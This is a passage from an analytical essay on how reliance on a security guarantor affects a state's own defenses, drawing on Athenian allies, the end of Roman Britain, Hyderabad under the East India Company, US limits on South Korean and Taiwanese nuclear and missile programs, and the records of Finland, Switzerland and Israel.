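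The crews mattered as much as the ships. Plutarch, writing about 500 years later, says in his *Life of Cimon* that the Athenian general accepted money and empty ships from allies who preferred to stay home and farm. Cimon used their money to train one Athenian crew after another, while the allies became "unwarlike merchants instead of warriors". Blackman doubts that Cimon was personally responsible, because Plutarch elsewhere credits the training to Pericles, but accepts the detail about the empty ships.

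Blackman adds a less moralizing explanation. A trireme, the standard oared warship, lasted a little over 20 years if it wasn't sunk. Many allied ships dated from about 480 BC, so by the 450s their owners faced a large bill for replacements, and a fixed annual payment may have looked safer. A city could give up its navy this way without deciding to disarm, by not replacing ships as they wore out.

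Some of the allies' naval skill probably survived. Blackman thinks the larger cities may have kept a few warships, and many experienced rowers from allied cities may have hired themselves out to Athens. These rowers would have stayed in practice, but their own cities couldn't rely on them in a revolt.

The best-documented revolts don't test Thucydides' explanation well, because the rebels had kept their fleets and lost anyway. Thasos, an island in the northern Aegean, rebelled in 465 BC with perhaps 50 to 60 ships, and Athens captured 33 of them in one battle. Samos had 75 ships at sea in 440 BC, including 20 transports, and won one of three battles before it surrendered. Mytilene, the main city on Lesbos, was still building defenses and stockpiling supplies in 428 BC when informers warned Athens. Ten of its ships were in Athens' harbor, serving with the Athenian fleet.

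Blackman names Miletos and Erythrai as likely examples of allies that rebelled after failing to supply ships. But each city probably owed only eight to ten ships, so Athens would have beaten them even if their crews had been fully trained. Thucydides lived close to the events, and his account of how the allies became weak is convincing, but lost skill was only one reason the revolts failed.

The allies' danger also differed from the one in the argument about guarantors, because Athens had not abandoned them and they were trying to escape it. Thucydides therefore supports the claims that relying on a guarantor lowers effort and that low effort erodes experience, but he gives no evidence about how much warning allies get before a guarantor fails.

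### How Roman rule in Britain ended

Rome invaded Britain in AD 43 and ruled most of the island for more than 350 years. In 383 Magnus Maximus, a Roman commander there, proclaimed himself emperor and took troops to the continent. Zosimus writes in his *New History* that Vandals, Alans and Suebi were later plundering Gaul, and that the army in Britain, afraid they would cross the Channel next, chose three emperors of its own in quick succession. The third, Constantine III, also took part of the army to Gaul, in 407.

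Nobody knows how many soldiers Constantine III left behind in Britain. Historians long assumed that he took all or much of the garrison and that it never came back, according to Esmonde Cleary's *Introduction* to a volume on Britain in AD 410. Higham, in *Did Roman Britain Ever End?* (2026), writes that army units remained in the north. Around 409, with most of Constantine's army in Spain and raiders attacking, the Britons rejected his government. Direct Roman rule, taxation and protection ended around this time.

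*The Roman Withdrawal from Britain*, a recent paper, argues, partly from church appointments, pottery and coins, that Rome may have kept an official presence in Britain as late as about 435 to 440.

### The letter of Honorius

In the traditional account, the western emperor Honorius wrote to the cities of Britain in 410 and told them to look after their own defense. The only evidence is part of one sentence in Zosimus, in a passage about how Alaric, king of the Goths, was forcing cities in northern Italy to accept a rival emperor. Zosimus does not explain the letter and goes straight on to how Honorius paid his soldiers.

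Some scholars therefore think the letter went to Bruttium, the toe of Italy. A copyist could easily confuse the Greek names for Bruttium (Brettia) and Britain (Brettania). Bartholomew (1982), in *Fifth-Century Facts*, points out that a scribe made the same mistake when copying another text, in a passage about Bruttium's chief city. Honorius would also have had trouble reaching Britain, because Constantine III controlled much of Gaul.

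The historian E. A. Thompson defended the traditional reading, suggesting that Zosimus changed his mind mid-sentence about what he wanted to say. Bartholomew replies that everything around the letter still concerns Italian politics. But Bruttium isn't a perfect fit either, because it is at the opposite end of Italy from the cities Zosimus has just named, and Alaric marched there only after sacking Rome in August 410.

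The dispute affects how much warning we think the Britons had more than how well we think they could fight. If Honorius did write to Britain, he was probably accepting what the Britons had already done for themselves the year before. If he wrote to Bruttium, we have no record of any emperor telling the Britons that Roman protection was over. Rome had lost control of Britain before and recovered it, and Higham thinks everyone must have expected Rome to recover it again. Like the Afghan and South Vietnamese presidents, the Britons may not have realized that the withdrawal was final.

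### Gildas and Zosimus

The two main accounts of what the Britons did next are hard to reconcile. Gildas, in *On the Ruin of Britain*, describes the Britons as helpless. He says Maximus had taken away their soldiers and young men, leaving Britain "utterly ignorant as she was of the art of war" (Giles translation), and that raiders from Scotland and Ireland oppressed it for many years. In his account, the Britons repeatedly begged Rome for help, and the Romans eventually told them to get used to arms and defend themselves. Zosimus, by contrast, writes that the Britons took up arms, ran great risks, and freed their cities from the barbarians attacking them.

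| | Gildas | Zosimus |
|---|---|---|
| Who and when | A British monk, probably in the first half of the sixth century | A pagan historian in the eastern empire, early in the sixth century |
| Purpose | To condemn the sins of the Britons | To explain Rome's decline |
| Source for these events | Unknown | Probably Olympiodorus, who lived through them |
| The Britons as fighters | Untrained and helpless without Rome | Able to drive off attackers alone |
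| Main weakness | Almost no dates, and serious errors | Careless, with only a few lines on Britain |

Gildas says in his preface that he will tell the deeds of an "indolent and slothful race". He modeled the Britons on the Israelites of the Old Testament, whom God punished with foreign invaders, so military failure was part of his religious message. His chronology is also poor. He dates the northern frontier walls to after Maximus left, more than 250 years too late for Hadrian's Wall.

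A bigger problem with using Gildas as evidence of atrophy is that he thought the Britons were already "unwarlike" when Rome conquered them, so his account doesn't show that Roman protection made them that way. He says they submitted to Roman threats without resistance. In fact, British tribes fought the Romans for decades, and Boudicca's revolt in AD 60–61 came after the invasion.

Thompson, in *Zosimus on the End of Roman Britain* (1956), ranked Zosimus among the most incompetent Greek historians but argued that this passage should still be taken seriously. Zosimus was copying from Olympiodorus, who was born around 365 and whose surviving fragments suggest that he was reliable. A chronicle written in Gaul also records that Saxons devastated Britain at about this time, which supports Zosimus' account of the attack but not of the British victory.

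Bartholomew warns against building a detailed story on any of these texts. He notes that the Roman army stationed barbarian units of doubtful loyalty in cities. So the barbarians the Britons drove out may have included some of the troops who were supposed to protect them.

On balance, Zosimus is more reliable on 409, because he had a better source and less reason to invent a British success. He wrote only a few lines about it and doesn't say who fought. The fighters could have been newly armed farmers or soldiers Constantine had left behind.

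### Could civilians in Britain fight?

Rome, like some modern guarantors, chose to keep the people it protected from defending themselves. *The Militarisation of Roman Society* explains that the Romans kept soldiers and civilians apart and did not let civilians bear arms, though the distinction was beginning to break down. The policy started early in Britain. According to Bishop (2011), in *The Transformation of Administrative Towns in Roman Britain*, the Iceni, a tribe in eastern England, rebelled in AD 47 when the Romans took away their right to carry weapons. A law of 364 banned anyone from taking up arms without the emperor's knowledge. The emperor Valentinian III restored the right to use arms in 440, when Vandals threatened Italy.

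But Britain's population included many soldiers. By the fourth century, frontier units recruited many of their men locally, and soldiers' sons had to serve too. A ban on civilian weapons therefore wouldn't have left the island without people who could fight, as long as enough of these soldiers stayed after 407.

Some civilians may also have armed themselves. Current Archaeology's *Britannia a failed state* cites military-style buckles and belt fittings from civilian areas as evidence that many Britons acquired army equipment after a major barbarian attack in 367, much of it with official approval. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a buckle found in a civilian area might have belonged to a tax official. Henry (2026) mapped 1,334 late Roman belt fittings from Britain in *Fractured Britannia* and explains that soldiers and bureaucrats wore the same insignia, which local elites then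 copied.

Town walls would have helped even poorly trained defenders, because raiders who came by sea for plunder were unlikely to bring siege equipment. Most of Britain's larger towns had walls by the fourth century, and many had added projecting towers. The walls may have helped the Britons save their cities in 409, but they did little to protect the farms outside.

For comparison, Zosimus reports that local soldiers in Spain asked to keep guarding the pass from Gaul, as they had before, so that their safety wouldn't depend on strangers. Constantine's side gave the job to troops from Gaul instead. Here, people under Roman rule were willing to defend their own country, and the government turned them down.

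### Collapse without invasion

Archaeology provides more evidence about the economy than about fighting. In his 1989 book, Esmonde Cleary argued that Roman towns, industries and political structures collapsed quickly between about 380 and 430 because the empire had withdrawn. Critics object that archaeologists date Roman sites mainly by coins. New coins largely stopped arriving early in the fifth century, so a site can seem abandoned from then on even if people still lived there. People stayed at Wroxeter, a town near the Welsh border, and at Birdoswald, a fort on Hadrian's Wall, long after the last coins arrived. At a villa in Chedworth, in the west of England, someone could still pay for an elaborate mosaic in 425 or later.

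Decline had also begun before Rome left, so the withdrawal can't have started it. Higham lists falls in trade, coin use, manufacturing and the occupation of towns well before 410, and some southern forts were empty decades before that date.

Bishop argues that town life ended because the towns were tied to the imperial tax system and because Britain repeatedly revolted. Bishop rejects the older view that Germanic invaders ended it. Taxes had given farmers a reason to sell their produce, and army pay had put coins back into circulation. When the pay stopped, potters and builders lost customers, and any remaining garrison lost its wages, which can break up an army even if its soldiers still know how to fight.

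Other historians give military weakness a larger role. In the 1990s Higham and others argued that small groups of Anglo-Saxon warriors took over a British population that was, in Esmonde Cleary's summary, "militarily-inept". Geography gives this some support, since Anglo-Saxon rulers took the lowlands of the south and east, where civilian life had been most Roman, well before much of the north and west, where most of the garrison had been stationed. But the lowlands were also nearest to the invaders' homelands and offered defenders no mountains to retreat to. James Gerrard, by contrast, thinks that fifth-century elites in Britain were becoming more military, like those elsewhere in the western empire.

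The Britons also appealed to the Roman general Aëtius for help between 446 and 454, but none came. At some point a British ruler hired barbarian soldiers to guard the east coast and supplied them from land taxes. He may have done so because his own people couldn't fight. But Higham points out that hiring barbarians was also standard Roman practice, and the empire did it while it still had large armies of its own.

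### Two years or 60

The two accounts imply that the Britons took very different lengths of time to rebuild their defenses. In Zosimus' account, they were defending themselves by about 409, roughly two years after Constantine took his troops away. Gildas places their first victory after the appeal to Aëtius, more than 60 years after Maximus left. Neither interval is a reliable measure of rebuilding time, because we don't know how many trained soldiers remained in 409 or whether Gildas had his events in the right order.

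The Britons might have lost the lowlands to the Anglo-Saxons even if they had trained for war throughout Roman rule, so the loss is not conclusive evidence that relying on Rome had weakened them. Gaul, Spain and Italy also fell to barbarian rulers during the fifth century, although Roman field armies were still fighting there.

Britain therefore supports a more limited claim than the one usually drawn from it. Rome controlled the island's army, its pay and the right to bear arms, so the Britons had to improvise their own arrangements for all three when Roman rule ended. But the only writer who calls them ignorant of war thought they were already unwarlike before the Romans came, and according to the better source for 409, they fought successfully. Thucydides is stronger evidence that protected peoples lose military experience, because he explains how Athens' allies lost it.

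## Guarantors that discourage independent defense

Rome stopped civilians in its provinces from bearing arms. Later guarantors have usually dealt with governments that kept some right to refuse, so they have relied on treaty terms, money, control of technology and threats to leave. The United States has often held its allies back in one area while complaining that they did too little in others.

The most general motive is control. According to the Cato Institute, Washington signed a separate treaty with each Asian ally because it wanted to dominate the allies' security policies. A guarantor may also fear that a stronger ally will start a war. In 1949 the United States refused to give South Korea's army tanks or combat aircraft, partly because President Syngman Rhee talked openly of reunifying Korea by force. When North Korea invaded in 1950 with more than a hundred Soviet tanks, South Korea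 still had none.

Guarantors also have weapons and other goods to sell. In 1974 the US Senate passed an amendment that would cut American troops in Europe unless the allies offset more of the cost of keeping them there. According to the Cato Institute, the amendment led to nearly $2 billion in offsets, partly through German purchases of American goods.

### Hyderabad and the East India Company

The East India Company, a British trading company that had become a territorial power, made such arrangements into a system. In a subsidiary alliance, the Company stationed troops in an Indian prince's territory at the prince's expense. The Nizam, the ruler of Hyderabad in south-central India, had good reason both to want protection and to doubt it, because his Maratha neighbors had defeated him in 1795 while the Company stayed neutral. He had been building up an infantry force under French officers,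 and by 1798 it numbered 14,000, according to Arbuthnot's 1899 biography *Richard Colley Wellesley, Marquis Wellesley (1760-1842)*. Wellesley, the governor-general, broke up the force.

Wellesley was preparing for war with Mysore, whose ruler, Tipu Sultan, was seeking French help. Wellesley's treaty with the Nizam of September 1, 1798 raised the Company's force in Hyderabad to 6,000 Indian infantry with artillery, for which the Nizam paid 2,417,100 rupees a year. Once these troops arrived, the Nizam had to dismiss his French officers and break up their units so that "no trace of the former establishment shall remain". He could not hire other Europeans without the Company's consent, and he had to accept the Company's decision in any quarrel with the Peshwa, the leading Maratha ruler. British troops disarmed the French-led force that October without a battle, and Arbuthnot writes that its soldiers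 disbanded or came under British officers.

In a second treaty, in October 1800, the Company promised to defend Hyderabad as it defended its own territory, and enlarged its force there to 8,000 infantry and 1,000 cavalry. To pay for these troops, the Nizam gave the Company all the land he had gained as its ally in two wars against Mysore. He also promised never to attack another power, and to consult the Company before negotiating with one.

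The Nizam kept his own army under the treaty, but in wartime he had to contribute 6,000 infantry and 9,000 cavalry to fight alongside the Company's troops. The Company wanted to use his soldiers rather than eliminate them, and in 1812 it got a permanent Hyderabad Contingent with British officers, which the Nizam also paid for. According to *Economic crisis of the Nizams*, a page on the Indian government website Indian Culture, he borrowed at very high interest, fell permanently into debt to the British, and eventually gave up Berar and other districts to settle what he owed.

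The Company barred the new ruler of Mysore from having an army and charged him £280,000 a year for protection. The ruler of Oudh, in the north, agreed to reduce his own troops, though Arbuthnot calls them a disorderly rabble. Wellesley's brother Arthur, the future Duke of Wellington, wrote in 1803 that such treaties "annihilated the military power" of the governments that signed them. A year later he thought the benefits to Britain justified them, because they had kept the fighting against the Marathas away from the Company's territory. Thomas Munro, a British administrator who at first supported the system, came to believe it encouraged bad government, since a prince with British troops behind him had little to fear from his subjects.

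It's harder to say how much of its own capacity Hyderabad lost. Frenchmen had led the Nizam's best infantry, so the treaty partly replaced one foreign dependence with another, though he could have dismissed the French. When British protection ended in August 1947, the Nizam tried to stay independent, and in September 1948 the Indian army took Hyderabad in five days. India surrounded the state and had about 20 times its population, so Hyderabad would probably have lost even if it had maintained its own army throughout.

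### South Korea's nuclear program

Like the Nizam, President Park Chung Hee of South Korea began to build an independent force after his guarantor disappointed him. In 1970 the Nixon administration told him that it would withdraw one of its two infantry divisions, about 20,000 troops, from the country. Park objected, particularly because two South Korean divisions were fighting beside the Americans in Vietnam, but the American division had left by the spring of 1971. His government then secretly began looking for a way to make nuclear weapons.

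To build nuclear weapons, South Korea needed plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant to separate it from the rest of the fuel. South Korea arranged to buy the plant from France and negotiated with Canada for a power reactor and for a research reactor of the kind that had produced the plutonium for India's nuclear test in May 1974. That test made American officials look more closely at such purchases. By early 1975 they had concluded that South Korea could have a small number of nuclear weapons, and missiles to carry them, within about ten years.

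South Korea ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that April, but it kept the French contract, and in June Park said publicly that his country would build nuclear weapons if it lost American nuclear protection. Starting that summer, the United States demanded that he cancel the plant, but he refused for months. Washington held up financing for an American power reactor that South Korea wanted. In December, Ambassador Richard Sneider asked the government whether it was ready to risk its access to American technology and loans and its political and security partnership with the United States. South Korea gave up the plant in January 1976.

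The pressure stopped the purchase but didn't remove South Korea's reason for seeking it. When President Jimmy Carter announced in 1977 that he would withdraw the remaining American ground troops, some South Koreans again called for nuclear weapons. Related research continued at a lower level but largely ended after Park's assassination in 1979, because his successor, Chun Doo-hwan, had taken power in a coup and needed American support.

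### Taiwan's program and a defector

Taiwan started its nuclear weapons program after China first tested a nuclear weapon in 1964. It bought a research reactor from Canada, of the same type as India's, and began to acquire the means to separate plutonium. American officials objected in 1976 and 1977, and Taiwan promised not to reprocess fuel. The United States recognized the government in Beijing in 1979 and ended its defense treaty with Taiwan a year later. Taiwanese scientists kept working, apparently so that Taiwan could build a weapon within months of an order rather than to produce a stockpile.

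The Americans knew a great deal about this work because Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, was informing the Central Intelligence Agency. In January 1988 the agency brought Chang to the United States. President Chiang Ching-kuo died the same month, and the Reagan administration took its demands to his successor, Lee Teng-hui. Lee agreed to shut down the research reactor and dismantle the equipment for separating plutonium. Taiwan could hardly refuse, because it depended on the United States for weapons and nuclear fuel. American companies had built its nuclear power stations, which produced about half of its electricity in the mid-1980s.

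Both governments invested in weapons because they no longer trusted the guarantee, and the guarantor made them end the programs. These cases differ from that of an ally that stays weak because it trusts its guarantor.

### Inhibition, and when alliance pressure works

In *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), the historian Francis Gavin argues that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, to friends as well as enemies, has been a central goal of American strategy since 1945. A small state with a few nuclear weapons could deter the United States, ignore its advice or drag it into a nuclear war. The tools of inhibition include export controls, sanctions, arms sales, treaties (sometimes negotiated with the Soviet Union over the heads of allies) and security guarantees. On this account, the United States promised to defend some allies partly to keep them from building the bomb, so their dependence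 was one of the purposes of the guarantee.

Gene Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) argues that threatening to abandon an ally that seeks nuclear weapons works only if two conditions hold. The ally must depend on the guarantor for its military security, so that losing this protection would be worse than going without nuclear weapons. The guarantor must also convince the ally that it will stay if the ally complies, because an ally that expects to be abandoned anyway has strong reason to keep pursuing them. Gerzhoy's main case is West Germany, whose leaders doubted the American guarantee for years and, in this account, gave up the nuclear option under American threats to leave.

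Lanoszka also stressed American coercion in 2015 but gives it a smaller role in *Atomic Assurance* (2018). The book argues that a guarantor can more easily keep an ally from starting a nuclear weapons program than stop one that has begun. It also argues that an ally's economic and technological dependence gives the guarantor better leverage than a threat of abandonment, because the threat confirms the fear that led the ally to start the program.

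The South Korean case can't settle this disagreement, because Sneider put loans, technology and the security partnership into the same warning. The Taiwanese case slightly favors *Atomic Assurance*, because by 1988 the United States had no defense treaty left to threaten, and it still got Taiwan to end its nuclear weapons program. But the American arms that Taiwan stood to lose were also a kind of protection, so the military and economic threats overlapped there too.

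### The limits on South Korean missiles

In 1978, South Korea tested its first ballistic missile, which was adapted from an American air-defense missile. The United States controlled much of the technology, and in 1979 it got South Korea to accept limits on the missiles it could build. The two governments relaxed those limits four times, mostly as North Korea's missiles improved.

| Year | Maximum range | Maximum warhead weight |
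|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km | 500 kg |
| 2001 | 300 km | 500 kg |
| 2012 | 800 km | 500 kg, or more at shorter ranges |
| 2017 | 800 km | No limit |
| 2021 | No limit | No limit |

A missile with a range of 180 km could hit Pyongyang from near the border but could not reach most of North Korea. By the 1990s North Korea had missiles that could hit any part of the South.

The limits held back South Korea's forces much more than its ability to produce missiles. The most serious interruption came in the early 1980s, when Chun's government dismissed hundreds of people from the state weapons laboratory and stopped missile work. Chun restarted the work after North Korean agents tried to kill him in Burma in October 1983, and engineers tested a new missile about two years later. The break had been too short for the experts to lose much of their knowledge. South Korea also moved quickly when the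 last limits ended in May 2021. It test-fired a missile from a submarine that September, and in 2024 it displayed a ballistic missile whose warhead reportedly weighs about eight tons.

An ally that keeps designing weapons up to a fixed limit can therefore exceed that limit soon after the guarantor lifts it. Taiwan had less to resume after 1988 because it had closed its reactor and dismantled its equipment.

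### American policy toward a European defense

In the early 1950s the United States wanted Europe to be more independent. The Eisenhower administration hoped for a European "Third Force" that could replace American troops, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles threatened an "agonizing reappraisal" of the American commitment if the Europeans didn't create a joint army. The French parliament rejected that plan in 1954.

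American policy was different after the Cold War. In December 1998 Britain and France declared that the European Union should be able to act militarily on its own. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright responded that European efforts must not diminish NATO, duplicate what it already had or discriminate against its members outside the EU. In 2003, when France, Germany, Belgium and Luxembourg proposed a separate EU military headquarters, the American ambassador to NATO, Nicholas Burns, called such plans "one of the greatest dangers to the transatlantic relationship". The Cato Institute, which wants the United States to do less for its allies, describes this policy as an attempt to smother European autonomy.

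There was also a practical case against duplication, since European governments were cutting their budgets and a second headquarters would have competed with NATO's for the same staff and troops. Albright's position also left France and Germany free to buy more refuelling aircraft for NATO's use. American disapproval made an independent command harder to create, but it can explain only a small part of what European armies lost after 1990.

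The United States also objected to European rules on arms contracts. In May 2019 two American under secretaries, Ellen Lord and Andrea Thompson, complained to the EU that the rules of its new weapons development fund would shut out American companies, and suggested that the United States might retaliate. In 2025 the EU created €150 billion of defense loans and required that at least 65 percent of the value of purchases made with them come from Europe or a few partner countries. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told European ministers that the United States would take a negative view of excluding American firms. Yet the administration was also pressing NATO members to spend 5 percent of GDP on defense and related needs, and in June 2025 they agreed to do so by 2035. In a trade statement that August, the EU said it planned to buy substantially more American military equipment.

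Fiott (2026) remarks in *Defence* that Americans tired of Europe's dependence also worry about losing contracts to European competitors. Fix and Fiott (2026) describe Washington's problem in *Europe's Defense Dilemma* as how to reduce its military commitment while keeping its political and industrial influence. The changes in NATO's command structure are an example. European officers are taking over all three of the joint commands that would run large operations. But the United States has taken the maritime command from Britain, so it now leads the land, air and maritime commands, and an American remains the top commander.

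Fix and Fiott point out that replacing NATO's top commander would have practical consequences, because that officer also leads American forces in Europe and connects NATO to American nuclear weapons. So Europeans can take on much more of the work and still be unable to act alone. The same is true if they buy more F-35s, which depend on American support. By October 2026 the United States had suspended its aid to Ukraine, including warnings of ballistic missile attacks, which gave Europeans a recent reason to worry about functions that another government can switch off.

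### Did the allies make a fair bargain?

Perhaps the allies chose restraint because they thought it was a good deal. West Germany is the best example of the bargain Lanoszka describes. In the late 1950s it joined France and Italy in a project to build a European nuclear force, but Charles de Gaulle canceled it after returning to power in France. West German governments then used the possibility of a nuclear weapon of their own to secure the American commitment, and won changes to the NPT. Mira Rapp-Hooper, an alliance scholar quoted by the Cato Institute, concludes that if the United States wanted control over its allies' policies, it shouldn't complain that they spent too little.

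Even the Nizam gained something from his guarantor. The first treaty describes him as asking for more British troops, though the British had an interest in describing him that way. Within 20 years the Company had destroyed Tipu's government in Mysore and removed the Peshwa, while the Nizam's family ruled Hyderabad until 1948. South Korea kept most of the American troops stationed there and gained access to American reactors and loans. Taiwan may have become safer without the bomb, because China might have attacked to stop it from getting one.

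But the fairness of a bargain made under a threat depends on how good the weaker side's alternatives are, and these differed a great deal. West Germany had enough importance and industry to demand something in return. South Korea had a hostile army within 50 kilometers of its capital, and it gave in after the United States called the whole alliance into question. The Nizam had just lost a war that the Company stayed out of.

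A fair bargain also requires both sides to keep to it. Carter announced the withdrawal of American ground troops about a year after South Korea had given up the French plant. Opposition in Washington, Seoul and Tokyo stopped most of the withdrawal, but South Korea had no way to hold the United States to the deal. Taiwan gave way in 1988 to the United States, which had already ended their treaty. Lanoszka cites Taiwan as proof that a weak ally can suffer from agreements between its guarantor and its enemy. "Bargain" therefore describes the West German case reasonably well, but the other three much less accurately.

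### What this does to the free-riding explanation

Free riding and imposed weakness predict different responses when an ally loses confidence in its guarantor. A free rider will build up its defenses, while a restrained ally will try to but can do so only up to a limit.

Such a limit has no effect while a state trusts its guarantor, but it starts to hurt when the guarantee becomes doubtful. By the formula from the earlier worked example, a state with an income of 50 whose guarantor has 5 units of defense wants to spend 2.5 − 4.75s on its own defense, where s is the share of the guarantor's defense it can count on. Suppose the guarantor forbids it to spend more than 1. As long as s is above about 0.32, the state wants to spend no more than 1 anyway, and an observer would see only a contented free rider. If s falls to 0.1, the state wants to spend about 2 but is allowed only 1.

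Guarantors seldom limit an ally's whole defense budget. South Korea introduced a special defense tax in 1975, the same year the United States was pressing it to give up the reprocessing plant. Military spending statistics would reflect South Korea's serious effort but not the weapon it wasn't allowed to have. Studies of allied budgets may therefore overstate free riding by allies whose guarantor has held them back.

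Trusting a guarantor, and so putting less effort into self-defense, is therefore only one way a state becomes dependent. A state can also become dependent on a guarantor it distrusts, if the guarantor has enough leverage to stop it from building an alternative. Such a state may recognize the danger early and still be unable to rebuild its defenses in the time it has, because starting to do so could drive the guarantor away.

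## Finland, Switzerland and Israel: states that kept their own defenses

Finland, Switzerland and Israel have had much more freedom to arm themselves than South Korea or Taiwan, and people often cite them as proof that a small country can keep the ability to fight. They are evidence against the claim that relying on a guarantor weakens a country's own defenses only if they kept that ability while relying on one. Finland joined an alliance with a guarantor only in 2023, Switzerland has never joined one, and Israel has a very generous supplier that has not promised by treaty to defend it.

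### Finland before NATO

When the Soviet Union invaded Finland in November 1939, Britain and France planned to send troops, but Finland had to make peace before any arrived. It lost about a tenth of its territory in that war and the one that followed, but kept its independence. In 1948 it signed a treaty with the Soviet Union under which Soviet forces might help it repel an attack by Germany or Germany's allies. The treaty made the Soviet Union something like a guarantor on paper, though the Soviet Union was also the country most likely to invade Finland.

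That treaty lapsed in 1992. Finland joined the European Union in 1995, and since 2009 the EU's treaty has required members to aid any member that is attacked, though the EU has no army. So during the decades when Germany was giving up most of its tanks, Finland had to assume it would fight mainly alone.

Nearly all Finnish men are liable for military service, which lasts 165 to 347 days, and those who serve then join the reserve. In the early 2020s Finland had roughly 870,000 reservists in a population of 5.6 million, and planned to call up 280,000 in wartime. It had about 1,500 artillery weapons, counting heavy mortars and rocket launchers, far more than Germany had. Finland bought some of its weapons cheaply because other countries were disarming. Some of its guns and ammunition came from the former East German army, and its tanks came from German and Dutch surplus.

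Finland's preparations also cover civilians. The law requires large new buildings to include a shelter, and the country's shelters can hold about 4.8 million people. A state agency keeps several months' supply of grain and fuel.

Finland kept its own defenses without an unusually large budget. It spent around 1.4 percent of GDP on defense for much of the 2010s, close to Germany's share. Because conscripts receive only a small allowance, the same money trains far more soldiers, but it pays for fewer professional units that can serve abroad.

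Finland also made cuts after the Cold War. It reduced its planned wartime strength to 230,000 by 2015, and for several years it saved money by calling up far fewer reservists for refresher training. It reversed both decisions after Russia seized Crimea. Unlike Germany, Finland still had the conscripts, training grounds and guns to do so.

Before 2023, Finland had no guarantor and bordered a much larger country that had invaded it, and it kept its defenses. The theory of free riding predicts roughly this, so we can't infer from Finland's record whether a protected state would do the same.

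### Finland since 2023

Finland's record can test the effect of a guarantee only from April 2023, when the country joined NATO, and so far its defense spending has risen. The 2024 budget was expected to bring defense spending to 2.3 percent of GDP, as O'Dwyer (2023) reported in *Finland's 2024 defense budget targets arms restocking, border security*. The 2027 budget bill provides €7 billion, or 2.6 percent of GDP, €600 million more than in 2026, according to Kalinina's article in a Russian business magazine, *Finland Will Raise Its 2027 Military Budget to 2.6% of GDP*. The two reports may not count exactly the same spending, but it is clearly rising.

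Finland has kept conscription as well. About 12,500 recruits were due to start service in July 2026, according to the Finnish Defence Forces' *Contingent 2/26 to start service in a new era* (2026), and a second intake starts each January. In *Finlands defense minister talks NATO, Ukraine and fishing* (Lee-Frampton, 2026), the defense minister says that Finns know Russia is a threat and must "be prepared to invest heavily".

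Three years is too short to show much. The statistical studies suggest that a guarantee lowers spending gradually, over decades, and Finland joined during the largest European war since 1945, at a time when allies were beginning to doubt the United States. Part of the spending increase pays for 64 American F-35 fighters Finland chose in December 2021, before it applied for membership. The guarantee has since become more visible. NATO formally established land forces in Finland on June 6, 2026, as Valtioneuvosto, the Finnish government, announced in *Naton eteentyönnetyt maajoukot Suomessa aloittavat toimintansa 6. kesäkuuta* (2026). A better test would be whether Finland still called up its reservists after Russia had seemed harmless for 20 years.

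### Switzerland, a neutral among allies

Switzerland has had that sort of long calm, and its army shrank much more than Finland's. The Swiss army is a militia, in which most soldiers are civilians who train for a few months and then return for short refresher courses. During the Cold War it could mobilize more than a tenth of the country's population within days.

| Planned wartime strength | Finland | Switzerland |
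|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | about 530,000 | over 600,000 |
| Late 2000s | 350,000 | 220,000 |
| 2018 | 280,000 | 100,000 |

Swiss defense spending fell to roughly 0.7 percent of GDP. The army closed most of its mountain fortresses and retired much of its artillery. In February 2014 the co-pilot of an Ethiopian airliner hijacked it and flew it to Geneva in the early morning. Italian and French fighters escorted it because the Swiss air force then flew such missions only during office hours.

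In December 2025 the Swiss army's outgoing chief, Thomas Süssli, told the newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* that Switzerland could not defend itself against a full-scale attack and that only a third of its soldiers would be fully equipped in an emergency.

Switzerland could let this happen partly because of where it is. NATO members surround Switzerland and neutral Austria, so an army from the east would have to fight its way through the alliance to reach Zurich. Olson and Zeckhauser's point about Belgium applies even to a non-member, because NATO can't stop an invasion of Germany without also shielding the Swiss. Switzerland gets this protection without paying dues, hosting bases or sending troops to other countries' wars, but it has no promise of help and no say in what NATO does.

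Switzerland's safety since 1945 has depended on which states surround it. From 1940 to 1944, Germany, its allies and the territory they occupied almost completely enclosed the country, and the Swiss mobilized hundreds of thousands of soldiers and prepared to retreat into the Alps.

The shield also works less well against some weapons. A tank has to cross Germany or Italy, but a long-range missile can fly over them, and the neighbors have no obligation to shoot it down. Cyberattacks and sabotage don't have to cross anyone's front line. The Swiss government seems to see the problem this way. In June 2026 it said it would concentrate the army on defense again, mainly against attacks from a distance and hybrid threats, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss armed forces to refocus on defence* (2026). By August the army needed another CHF970 million for air defense, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss army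 wants extra CHF970 million for air defence* (2026).

Paying for this has been difficult. The government first proposed raising value-added tax by 0.8 percentage points, then cut it to 0.5 after criticism (Swissinfo, *Swiss government proposes 0.5% VAT hike to finance defence spending*, 2026). Parliament approved CHF3.4 billion for the army in September (Swissinfo, *Parliament approves CHF3.4 billion for Swiss Armed Forces*, 2026). But in October two parties on the right were still looking for a way to finance rearmament without the tax or a special fund (Kern, *Keine Mehrwertsteuer, kein Fonds*, 2026).

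Switzerland is a poor example of a state that kept its defenses, because it preserved its army's equipment much less well than its system for producing soldiers. It kept the militia, the legal duty to serve and shelter space for practically its whole population, and in 2013 about 73 percent of voters rejected a proposal to end conscription.

### Israel and the French embargo

Israel learned early that a foreign supplier can cut off arms sales. In the 1950s and 1960s, France provided most of Israel's combat aircraft. In June 1967, days before the Six-Day War, President Charles de Gaulle halted French arms deliveries, and France never delivered 50 Mirage fighters that Israel had ordered. Britain later declined to sell Israel Chieftain tanks.

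Israel responded by building a copy of the Mirage, then a more powerful fighter called the Kfir, and from 1979 the Merkava tank. But the Kfir had an American engine, so the United States could veto exports, and in 1977 it blocked a sale to Ecuador. Israel's next fighter, the Lavi, depended heavily on American money. In 1987, under pressure from Washington and worried about the cost, the Israeli cabinet canceled the project by a single vote. Since then Israel has bought its fighters from the United States.

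The embargo did lead to an arms industry that is now one of the world's largest exporters. The industry specializes in missile defense, drones, radar and electronics rather than aircraft and other large equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Foreign Aid to Israel* (2025). For that equipment, Israel largely replaced dependence on France with dependence on the United States.

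### American aid and the wars since 2023

In a 2016 agreement, the United States pledged Israel $38 billion in military aid for fiscal years 2019 to 2028, including $33 billion in grants for buying weapons and $5 billion for missile defense. Israel still spends heavily on its own defense, at 8.8 percent of GDP in 2024, one of the highest shares in the world. The annual grant equals only about 14 percent of its defense budget.

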